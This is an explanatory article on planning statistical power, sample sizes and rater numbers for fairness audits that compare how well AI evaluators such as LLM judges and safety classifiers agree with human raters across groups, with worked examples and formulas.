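# Statistical power and sample size in fairness audits of AI evaluators

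## What a fairness audit of an AI evaluator measures

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, labels or ranks content in place of a person. Examples include large language models that grade other models' answers (LLM judges), reward models that score a chatbot's answers during its training, safety classifiers that flag harmful text, and programs that mark essays. Developers use AI evaluators because human judgment is slow and expensive. An item is anything to be judged, such as a conversation, comment or essay, and a rater is a person who judges items.

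Before relying on an evaluator, developers usually have human raters judge a sample of the same items and measure how well the evaluator agrees with them. A single overall agreement figure can hide systematic bias. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that run significance tests directly on LLM judges' scores. For many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly, probably because even a small systematic bias looks significant when the judge's scores have little random noise.

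A fairness audit tests whether an evaluator agrees with human judgment equally well across groups of people. The agreement gap is the difference in that agreement between two groups. Audits use human judgment as the standard because many evaluation tasks have no other. For example, no instrument measures how offensive a comment is, and people disagree about it partly along social lines. For such tasks, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* that it matters whose judgments the evaluator reproduces, as well as how accurate it is.

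### Groups of raters and groups of items

A fairness audit can compare groups of raters or groups of items. Rater groups are subgroups of the people who gave the human ratings. For example, men and women rate the same online comments for offensiveness, and the auditor checks whether the evaluator's scores are closer to the men's ratings than to the women's. Item groups differ in whose work, language or identity the items concern. For example, an essay scorer marks essays by native speakers and by learners of English, and the auditor checks whether its marks match teachers' marks equally well for both groups.

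These two audits need different samples. When the groups are raters, both groups can rate every item, and the auditor compares each evaluator score with two sets of ratings. Some items are hard for everybody, and much of that shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison. The auditor mainly lacks raters, since a handful of women cannot represent women in general. When the groups are items, each essay belongs to only one group, and the auditor has to collect enough essays from each. The same teachers can mark all of them. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) works out sample sizes for audits of this kind, in which every data point belongs to exactly one group.

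### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same label. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, illustrate it with a hypothetical pair of obstetricians who class 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Both choose "abnormal" for 6 recordings and "normal" for 11, and they disagree on 3, so their percent agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%. The calculation is the same if an AI evaluator replaces one of the obstetricians.

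Some of that agreement would arise by luck. One obstetrician called 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. Had each handed out labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of recordings. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

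Kappa falls when one label is very common, even if the judges agree just as often. In the scenarios plotted in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes visible once a label covers more than about 60% of items. This matters for fairness audits because safety data are often skewed in this way, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a data set with raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59.

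A hypothetical example shows how this could produce a gap (author's calculation). An evaluator and a rater each label 100 comments in one language and 100 in another, and they agree on 90 in each language. In the first language, both call half the comments toxic, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. In the second, both call a tenth toxic, so chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44. An auditor who looked only at kappa would report a large gap between the languages, even though percent agreement is the same in both.

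Two published figures may also be calculated from different items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. The percentage leaves out pairs that humans called a tie. With two equally common labels and no ties, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 (author's calculation), so the correction for chance probably explains only part of the gap between 84.9% and 0.511.

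For numerical scores, auditors often average a group's ratings of each item and calculate the Pearson correlation, r, between those averages and the evaluator's scores. It measures how closely the two rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose an evaluator scores four conversations 1, 2, 4 and 5 for harmfulness, and the shares of a group who call them unsafe are 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. Then r is 0.93 (author's calculation).

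Averages throw away disagreement inside the group, so some researchers compare whole distributions of ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which counts how much of one distribution must move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn it into the other. They divide the distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1, so that 1 means identical distributions and 0 means opposite extremes. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment on a five-point scale of offensiveness:

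| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 70B, predicted share | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The men and the women have the same mean rating, so the model is equally far from both when only means are compared. The distribution measure gives the model a similarity of 0.76 to the men and 0.64 to the women (author's calculation from the published counts). Eight raters and one comment are too few to support a conclusion about the model in general.

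Whichever measure the auditor picks, the result also depends on whether the evaluator is compared with individual ratings or with a pooled label such as the panel's median, which is less noisy. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, point out that earlier studies favored the evaluator by scoring it against the pooled label while comparing human raters with one another. When they instead scored each rater against the median of the remaining raters, the best evaluators from three software-engineering studies all fell below the human baseline overall. The same problem arises in a fairness audit if one group's label pools more ratings than the other's.

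### Rating differences and agreement gaps

Groups of raters often differ in how severely they rate. This rating difference exists with or without an evaluator, and it does not establish an agreement gap, as an extension of the four-conversation example shows (invented data, author's calculation). The rows for groups A, B and C give the share of each group's raters who call each conversation unsafe.

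| | Conv. 1 | Conv. 2 | Conv. 3 | Conv. 4 | Average | Correlation with evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's score (1–5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | |
| Group A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| Group C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.31 |

Group B rates every conversation more harshly than group A, but the evaluator's scores correlate equally well with both groups' ratings, so there is a rating difference without an agreement gap. Group C is exactly as harsh as group A on average but objects to different conversations, and the evaluator's scores correlate poorly with its ratings. This creates an agreement gap between A and C even though their average ratings are the same.

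The result also depends on the measure, because a constant shift in severity doesn't affect correlation but may change percent agreement. If the evaluator labels conversations 3 and 4 unsafe, it matches 75% of the individual ratings in each group. If it labels all four safe, it matches 60% in group A and 40% in group B, so the difference in severity produces a gap in agreement. Correlation is probably the relevant measure for an evaluator that only ranks answers, but if the evaluator removes posts above a fixed threshold, the auditor needs to know how often its labels match the ratings.

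A dataset can be large enough to detect differences between demographic groups' ratings but too small to detect differences in how well an AI evaluator agrees with each group. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used a set of safety ratings in which earlier researchers had found significant differences between groups, but the set was too small to determine whether GPT-4 agreed better with some of those groups than with others.

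### What a statistical test can establish

The audit in this example is invented, and all calculations based on it are the author's own. An evaluator labels chatbot conversations safe or unsafe. Auditors collect 200 conversations in English and 200 in Spanish and have humans label each one. The evaluator matches 170 of the human labels in English (85%) and 156 in Spanish (78%), a gap of 7 percentage points. A new sample of 400 conversations would give a somewhat different gap, so the auditors need to know how much chance alone could have affected the one they observed.

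Auditors start from the null hypothesis that the evaluator agrees equally well with human labels in both languages across all the conversations it might meet. Singh and colleagues state it more generally as a gap no larger than a tolerance that the auditor fixes in advance, which can be zero. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the observed gap would be unlikely under it. A false positive is a finding of a gap where none exists, and a false negative is a failure to detect a gap that does exist. Auditors conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive. Power is the probability that the test detects a gap of a stated size if that gap exists, and the usual target is 80%.

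The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. For a share p of N items it is √(p(1 − p)/N), which gives 2.52 points for English and 2.93 for Spanish. The standard error of the gap is √(2.52² + 2.93²), or about 3.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and over many repeated audits about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. For this gap the interval runs from −0.6 to 14.6 points, which includes zero, so the auditors cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

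The auditors cannot declare the evaluator fair either, because the same interval includes a gap of 14 points. The minimum detectable gap, meaning the smallest true gap that a design detects with a chosen power, is about 11 points here at 80% power. If the true gap were 7 points, an audit of this size would detect it only about 44% of the time. Larger samples lower the minimum detectable gap. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies the same idea to bias in language models' decisions, calling it the minimal detectable effect, and reports biases as small as 1.5 points using between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs.

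To conclude that a gap is negligible, auditors need an equivalence test. It reverses the usual hypotheses by assuming that the gap is at least as large as a stated margin, then testing whether the data provide enough evidence that it is smaller. Singh and colleagues note that a company auditing its own model might prefer this reversal.

### Significant in one group, not in the other

Suppose the company in the invented audit requires agreement above 75%. The 95% interval for English, 80.1% to 89.9%, is entirely above that standard, while the interval for Spanish, 72.3% to 83.7%, includes it. The direct comparison did not establish a gap between the languages. The auditors could still truthfully write that agreement is significantly above the standard in English and not in Spanish, and most readers would take this as evidence of a gap.

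In an example from Gelman (2005), *the difference*, one experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error, which is clearly not. The difference between the two estimates is 15, but its standard error is 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The mistake is just as easy to make with correlations. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, show two groups of 20 people with virtually the same relationship between two variables, where the correlation is significant in only one group. An audit that reports a significant correlation between evaluator and raters in one demographic group but not in another has the same flaw.

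Testing each group separately can have a very high error rate. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, simulated 10,000 medical trials in which two groups of 30 patients improved by the same amount on average. Separate tests found a significant improvement in exactly one group in 37% of trials, while a direct comparison of the groups gave a false positive in 4.6%. If each separate test has power P, the chance of a split result is 2P(1 − P), which reaches 50% when P is one half. With three groups, the chance of a split result can reach 75%. Both calculations assume independent tests of equal power, so they apply most directly to item groups of equal size.

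Separate intervals can also mislead in the opposite direction. If each group's standard error were 2.5 points and the observed gap were 8 points, the two 95% intervals would overlap by almost 2 points, but the interval for the gap itself would run from about 1 to 15 points and exclude zero (author's calculation for independent groups). Arawjo recommends reporting the interval for the difference, and calculating it item by item when both sides of the comparison use the same items, because noise common to both sides then cancels.

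## How many items are needed to compare two groups

The invented audit of 200 English and 200 Spanish conversations had only a 44% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 percentage points. To raise that chance to 80%, the auditors would need about 480 conversations in each language (author's calculation). They could have calculated this before collecting any labels. The number of items needed depends on the gap they want to detect, how much the metric varies from item to item, how they divide the items between the groups, and the risks of error they accept.

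### The formula for two separate groups

Singh and colleagues derive a formula for comparing item groups. Call the metric's true values in the two groups M₁ and M₂, so that the true gap is M₁ − M₂. In a large sample, the estimate for each group follows an approximately normal distribution around the true value. Its variance is σ²/n, where n is the number of items from that group and σ² is the variance for a single item. For percent agreement, σ² = M(1 − M). The groups contain different items, so their random errors are independent and the variances add, as in the English and Spanish audit:

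standard error of the gap = √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

The auditor subtracts the tolerance from the estimated gap, divides by the standard error, and declares a gap if the result exceeds 1.96. This result varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1. For it to exceed 1.96 in 80% of samples, its average has to be 0.84 higher, at 2.80. Setting the average to 2.80 and solving for the total number of items N gives

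N = 2.80² × (σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p)) / (true gap − tolerance)²

where p is the share of items that come from the first group.

Suppose the evaluator matches 85% of human labels in one group and 80% in the other, and the tolerance is zero. The variances are 0.1275 and 0.16, and the formula gives 903 items per group. The table shows this case and two others, all at 5% significance and 80% power. The author calculated every sample size given here and below for comparing 85% agreement with a lower figure.

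| True agreement in the two groups | Items per group, equal groups | Total, equal groups | Total if the group with lower agreement is 10% of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 83% | 5,271 | 10,542 | about 30,470 |
| 85% and 80% | 903 | 1,806 | about 5,470 |
| 85% and 75% | 248 | 496 | about 1,580 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Allowing a tolerance also increases the sample, because the audit must then detect the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance. If the auditor tolerates 2 points and the true gap is 5, the excess is 3 points, and the required sample rises from 903 items per group to about 2,510.

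Unequal groups require a larger total sample because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. In the 5-point example, the sample of 5,470 contains about 547 items from the small group, and these account for 92% of the variance of the estimated gap. Even if the auditor knew the large group's agreement rate exactly, the audit would still need 503 items from the small group. An auditor who samples at random when one group is rare therefore pays for thousands of labels that add very little precision. Sampling each group separately is usually better.

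Singh and colleagues also show that the total is smallest when each group receives items in proportion to its standard deviation, so the first group's share is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂). Survey researchers call this rule Neyman allocation. For agreement of 85% and 80%, the best split is 47% to 53% and needs 1,800 items, only 6 fewer than equal groups. The rule matters more when the evaluator is nearly perfect in one group. For agreement of 98% and 80%, the best split is about 26% to 74% and saves 19% of the items (author's calculation).

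The formula is stricter than Singh and colleagues' hypothesis requires. They test whether the gap exceeds the tolerance in one direction, to the disadvantage of a group that the auditor names in advance. The 5% critical value for a one-sided test is 1.645, but they use 1.96, the value for a two-sided test. This lowers the risk of a false positive to 2.5% and raises the number of items needed by 27%, from 711 to 903 per group for the 5-point gap. Auditors who don't know in advance which group the evaluator serves worse need a two-sided test, for which 1.96 is correct.

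Some metrics use only part of the sample, so they can need larger samples. The true positive rate, for example, is the share of truly unsafe items that a safety classifier flags, so safe items don't count toward it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether people in a US survey have high incomes. Detecting a gap of 9 points between Black and white people in the rate of positive predictions takes 855 data points, but detecting a larger gap of 11 points in the true positive rate takes 1,379. If only a fifth of an auditor's conversations are unsafe, detecting the difference between true positive rates of 85% and 80% takes about 4,510 conversations per group.

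The auditor has to guess the agreement rates before measuring them. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the guess on earlier audits or a small pilot study, and recommend pooling the pilot data with the main data so that adapting the sample size to the pilot does not bias the result. The auditor would do better to plan for the smallest gap that would matter in practice than for the gap seen in a small pilot, which may be much larger than the true gap and lead to an audit with too few items.

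### When both groups rate the same items

If the groups consist of raters, both can judge every item. Suppose an evaluator labels comments as offensive or not, and each comment also has one label from men and one from women. The evaluator can match both labels, neither, only the men's or only the women's. The first two outcomes affect agreement with both groups equally, so the gap in agreement comes only from the discordant items, on which the evaluator matches one group but not the other. With only two possible labels, these are exactly the comments on which the men's and women's labels differ.

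McNemar's test compares the two kinds of discordant item. If the evaluator matches only the men on b items and only the women on c items, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If there is no true gap, each discordant item is equally likely to go in either direction. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 161 cancer patients whose doctors checked for a complete response before and after a further treatment. Sixteen patients gained a response and 6 lost one. The test leaves out the 139 patients whose status did not change, so z is (16 − 6)/√(16 + 6) = 2.13 and the p-value is 0.033.

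An exact version of the test, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, gives 0.053 for the same data. Fagerland and colleagues calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and found the exact version far too conservative. Its false positive rate averaged 2%, against a permitted 5%, and it had clearly lower power. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it was almost as powerful as the ordinary test.

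The number of items depends on how often the evaluator's matches with the two groups differ. If d is the share of discordant items and g is the gap, then

N = 2.80² × (d − g²) / g²

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for comparing two models on the same questions. If the evaluator agrees with men on 85% of comments and with women on 80%, the audit needs 464 comments when the men's and women's labels differ on 15% of them, and 778 when they differ on 25%. If the evaluator's agreement with one group were unrelated to its agreement with the other, the labels would differ on 29% of comments and the audit would need 903, the same as the number per group in the unpaired case. That is still half as many comments in total, although each would need a label from both groups.

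In 40 comparisons between language models on public benchmarks, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports the same pattern in simulations, where power for a given difference in accuracy rises as the two models' results agree more often.

Kotawala warns against calculating a sample size from the variance of only one side and then multiplying that size by 1 minus the correlation. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 items, but the correct number is 1,028.

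All these formulas assume that items are independent. Conversations from the same user, or questions on the same subject, tend to produce similar results, and a new one then adds less information than a conversation from somebody else. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of items per cluster, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar items within a cluster are. When clusters are large, even a small ICC can greatly increase the number of items needed. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions from 14 subjects, Kotawala estimated that detecting the difference between two models would take 432 questions if the questions were independent. The ICC was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the requirement rose to 13,621. Labels are also dependent when the same people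 rate many items, and adding items does not remove that dependence.

### Kappa and correlation

Auditors cannot use M(1 − M) as the variance of kappa. Kappa divides by 1 minus chance agreement, so it magnifies random noise when one label is very common. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove a general result that covers such cases. It applies to any metric that is a smooth function of the shares of items in a set of categories. For kappa with two labels, the categories are the four combinations of the evaluator's label and the human's. If pᵢ is the share in category i and gᵢ is how fast the metric changes as that share grows, the variance for a single item is

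σ² = Σ pᵢgᵢ² − (Σ pᵢgᵢ)²

This can go straight into the two-group formula.

In the earlier example of 100 comments in each of two languages, percent agreement has a standard error of 3 points in both. The standard error of kappa is 0.06 in the first language, where kappa was 0.80, and 0.15 in the second, where toxic labels were rare and kappa was 0.44 (author's calculations).

The number of items needed to detect a difference in kappa depends on how common each label is. With two equally common labels, kappas of 0.70 and 0.60 correspond to agreement of 85% and 80%, and detecting the difference takes 903 items per group. If the evaluator and the humans both use one label for only a tenth of items, detecting the same difference in kappa takes about 2,600 items per group.

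One response is to balance the labels by design. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to users' false medical claims, did this when checking its LLM judge against human raters. Each verdict made up half of the 480 items, which fixed chance agreement at 50%. Its power calculation was for testing a single kappa against a threshold of 0.60, which is easier than comparing two kappas. The kappa from a balanced sample may also differ from kappa on the evaluator's normal workload.

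The Pearson correlation has a different problem. Its random error depends on its true value. With 100 items, the standard error is about 0.10 when the true correlation is 0.2 but only 0.02 when it is 0.9, and near 1 the distribution of estimates is also lopsided. The Fisher transformation largely removes both problems by converting each correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For roughly normal data, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. To compare two correlations from separate sets of items, the auditor transforms both and divides the difference by √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)). With groups of equal size, 5% significance and 80% power, this gives

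n per group = 2 × 2.80² / (z₁ − z₂)² + 3

Distinguishing correlations of 0.80 and 0.70 requires 297 items per group, but distinguishing correlations of 0.30 and 0.20 requires 1,380, although the difference is 0.10 in both cases (author's calculations). The difference alone is therefore not enough to plan an audit.

The formula does not apply when two rater groups judge the same items, because both correlations then use the same evaluator scores and their errors are related. The auditor can instead use a bootstrap, which draws items at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the difference between the correlations. Each drawn item keeps both groups' ratings. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the difference varies.

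### Testing whether a gap is negligible

If a non-significant result counted as a pass, a company could pass almost any audit by keeping the sample small. But with enough data, a significance test flags even a trivial gap, as *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out.

An equivalence test avoids both problems because the auditor has to show that the gap is smaller than a margin δ, the largest gap that would be harmless in practice. The standard method is Schuirmann's two one-sided tests. One test has to rule out a gap of +δ or more and the other a gap of −δ or less, each at the 5% level. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5%.

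In the English and Spanish audit, the 90% interval runs from about 0.6 to 13.4 points, so the auditors could not call the gap negligible even with a generous margin of 10 points (author's calculation).

If the true gap is exactly zero, the sample size for 80% power is

n per group = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / δ²

The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 of the earlier formula because the test can now fail on either side, and each side gets half of the 20% risk. With true agreement of 85% in both groups, a margin of 5 points needs 874 items per group and a margin of 2 points needs 5,460. Assuming no gap is optimistic, and auditors who expect a small but real gap should plan for it. If agreement is really 85% and 83%, the audit needs about 1,850 items per group to show that the gap is within the 5-point margin (author's calculations).

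The margin is a judgment about harm and cannot be calculated from a formula. Auditors have to set it before seeing the data, because afterward they could always choose a margin wide enough to contain the interval. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's audit of its own software, which helps decide whether health insurance will cover a treatment. The company checked whether the confidence intervals for gaps in error rates fell within a tolerance band it had set beforehand. It also compared the width of each interval with the band, to avoid reading too much into imprecise estimates.

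If a wide interval crosses the edge of the band, the audit can't show whether there is a gap. The next step depends on the audit's purpose. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying a violation, where false accusations are the main worry, from screening for possible violations, where missing one is worse. A regulator deciding on a fine probably needs certification, and a developer looking for problems before release needs screening.

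### Groups too small for the normal approximation

The formulas so far rely on samples large enough for estimates to follow a normal distribution. In small groups, large gaps appear by chance. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, simulated a classifier with the same 10% error rate for everyone in a dataset of 1,000 people. When one group had only 10 members, the middle 90% of estimated gaps in the false positive rate ran from −11.5 to +18.8 points. An auditor relying on a single estimate could have concluded that the classifier was biased against either group.

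The usual large-sample test, the Wald test, divides the estimated gap by its estimated standard error. It can be badly wrong in small groups, often by understating the uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator matches the human label on all 12 items from a group. The estimated variance is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the 95% interval for agreement runs from 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for uncertainty despite the small sample.

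Ferrara and colleagues therefore use two methods and switch between them according to the size of the groups. They sort the data into four cells, one for each combination of group and outcome. If every cell contains at least 30 cases, they use the Wald test. If any cell is smaller, they use a Bayesian method, the Dirichlet–multinomial estimate. It works as follows:

1. Add 1 to the count in each cell. This represents a weak starting assumption that every combination of shares is equally plausible.
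2. Draw many sets of four shares at random from the Dirichlet distribution with those counts, which describes the shares that are plausible given the data.
3. Calculate the gap for each set and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If it excludes zero, declare a gap.

For the group with 12 matches out of 12, this method gives an interval for agreement of about 75% to 99.8% (author's calculation), a much more sensible estimate from 12 items.

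Ferrara and colleagues tested the method mainly on gaps in the rate of favorable decisions, using income and criminal justice data. The threshold of 30 is a rule of thumb, but on the income data the number of violations hardly changed as the threshold varied from 10 to 1,000. A threshold of 1, which means using the Wald test almost everywhere, raised the number from 1,097 to 1,159, probably because of false alarms in tiny groups.

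They also calculated how small a group can be for the test to remain useful. If 90% of the whole population receives an unfavorable decision, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show a disadvantage, even if every member receives an unfavorable decision. The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator that matches human labels on 90% of items overall. Even if it matches the labels on every item from a small group, an auditor needs at least 35 of those items to conclude that it serves that group better than the rest.

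Choi and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when an auditor cannot collect more data, but it doesn't solve the problem for very small groups. In the income data, one group had only two members in the test set. The Wald interval for its gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, and the bootstrap gave the same interval because resampling two people cannot produce an outcome that neither of them had. The Dirichlet–multinomial interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points. Choi and colleagues also suggest Newcombe's method for the difference between two proportions, which is safer for percent agreement because it performs well in small samples.

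In tiny groups, the Bayesian method's result depends as much on the starting assumption as on the data. When Ferrara and colleagues based that assumption on the training data instead, the upper end of the interval for the same two people fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 3.7. With 210 people in a group, the choice made almost no difference. An auditor who uses the method on a very small group should report the starting assumption along with the result.

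### Skewed measures and ABROCA

Some fairness measures cannot be negative, so random error always pushes them away from zero. One example is ABROCA, which is popular in research on educational software. It applies to any model that gives each item a score, such as the probability that a student will drop out or that a comment is toxic.

The user turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and flagging every comment that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

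An auditor could simply compare the AUC in two groups, but the curves may cross. The model might then work better for one group at strict thresholds and for the other at lenient ones, and the two differences could cancel out. ABROCA instead adds up the area between the curves and counts every difference as positive:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC₁(x) − ROC₂(x)| dx, for false positive rates x from 0 to 1

Two estimated curves practically never coincide, even if the true curves do, so ABROCA is above zero in almost every sample. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that worked equally well for two groups of equal size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test items, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 items, 95% of the simulated values fell in a range whose lower end was 0.03. An auditor who treated that range as an ordinary confidence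 interval would wrongly conclude that the model was biased, because the range excludes zero.

In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) found that ABROCA followed none of the standard distributions he tried, and proposed a randomization test. The auditor randomly shuffles the group labels and recalculates ABROCA many times. Any difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance, and the p-value is the share of shuffled ABROCA values that exceed the value calculated with the original labels.

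Borchers estimated the power of this test by generating many artificial datasets with a known difference in AUC and counting how often the test detected it. With 1,000 test items, half from each group, power reached 80% only for AUC differences of 0.1 or more. A difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 items. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, power stayed low even with 2,000 items. Test sets in educational research rarely exceed that size, so many published findings of "no bias" in this field probably come from tests that could have missed a substantial gap.

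These simulations varied only the AUC difference, so they do not measure how well the test detects curves that cross but have equal areas under them. Detecting such curves is the main reason to use ABROCA, and auditors who expect them can run their own simulation with crossing curves. The same approach works for any measure without a sample-size formula, including the similarity between distributions of ratings. Auditors can simulate data with the smallest gap that matters, apply the planned test, and increase the number of items until the test detects the gap in 80% of the simulated audits.

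## How many raters are needed, and how to divide a fixed budget

An auditor who needs 900 labels could collect them from 900 people or from three. The sample-size formulas so far treat the two cases alike, but labels from the same person are not independent. A rater who takes offense at any joke about religion will disagree with a lenient evaluator on hundreds of comments for the same reason, so that person's hundredth label adds much less information than the first.

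### What thousands of ratings from a few people are worth

The design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, also applies to raters, with each person's ratings as one cluster. Here m is the number of items each person rates, and the ICC, written ρ (rho) from here on, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between raters. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally precise. If 10 raters judge 300 items each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95, so the 3,000 ratings are only as precise as 3,000 / 15.95, or about 188, independent ratings.

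The same 3,000 ratings are worth more if the auditor spreads them over more people (author's calculations, here and in the next two paragraphs):

| Raters | Items per rater | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 15.95 | 188 |
| 30 | 100 | 5.95 | 504 |
| 100 | 30 | 2.45 | 1,224 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.45 | 2,069 |

Having the same 10 raters judge more items barely helps. If they judged 600 items each, their 6,000 ratings would provide as much information as 194 independent ratings, and that equivalent number could not exceed 10 / 0.05 = 200 however many items they judged.

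Even a ρ of 0.05 reflects substantial differences between raters. If the evaluator matches 85% of ratings on average, individual raters' agreement rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of raters agree with the evaluator on between 77% and 93% of items. The overall agreement rate from the 3,000 ratings has a standard error of 2.6 points, but an auditor who treated the ratings as independent would calculate 0.65 points. If two groups of 10 such raters had no true gap between them, that auditor would still find a statistically significant gap about 62% of the time.

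Simulations built on real ratings show a similar problem. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people rate automatic summaries of 100 news articles. They fitted a model that allowed raters to differ in harshness and in which summarizers they preferred, then used it to simulate ratings in which all summarizers were equally good. When the same three people judged every summary, standard tests found a difference between two summarizers in about 40% of simulations, eight times the nominal 5%. When 60 people split the same number of judgments, the rate was about 8%.

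Steen and Markert also reviewed 95 human evaluations of summarizers published from 2017 to 2019. Only 26 fully described how they assigned items to raters, and in almost all of those, a few people judged every item.

A simple correction is to calculate each rater's agreement rate and compare the two groups' rates with a t-test. The sample size is then the number of raters, and extra items only make each rater's rate more precise. This test treats the items as fixed, so it does not account for how the gap might differ with other items.

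### The minimum number of raters

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they show a sample of people a sample of words or faces and want conclusions that hold beyond both samples. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give power formulas for such experiments, extending a method they published in 2014. One of their designs matches an audit in which two rater groups judge the same items.

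Suppose that each group has R raters and that all of them judge the same N items. The auditor scores each rating 1 if the evaluator's label matches it and 0 if it does not. Each score is the sum of five parts:

- the group's true agreement rate
- a rater effect, because the evaluator agrees more with some people than with others in the same group
- an item effect, because some items are hard for everybody
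- a group-by-item effect, because on some items the evaluator sides with one group
- a residual, which contains everything else, such as one person's reaction to one comment

The auditor estimates a group's agreement rate by averaging all its scores. This averages R rater effects, which divides their variance by R, and N group-by-item effects, which divides theirs by N. It also averages NR residuals. The item effects are identical in both groups, so they cancel when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. The remaining errors are independent between the groups, so their variances add:

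variance of the gap = 2σ²(rater)/R + 2σ²(group×item)/N + 2σ²(residual)/(NR)

This is Judd and colleagues' formula, rewritten for R raters per group. Increasing the number of items, N, reduces the group-by-item and residual terms but not the rater term, so the variance cannot fall below 2σ²(rater)/R.

That sets a minimum number of raters. For 80% power at 5% significance, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors, so

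minimum R = 2 × 2.80² × σ²(rater) / gap²

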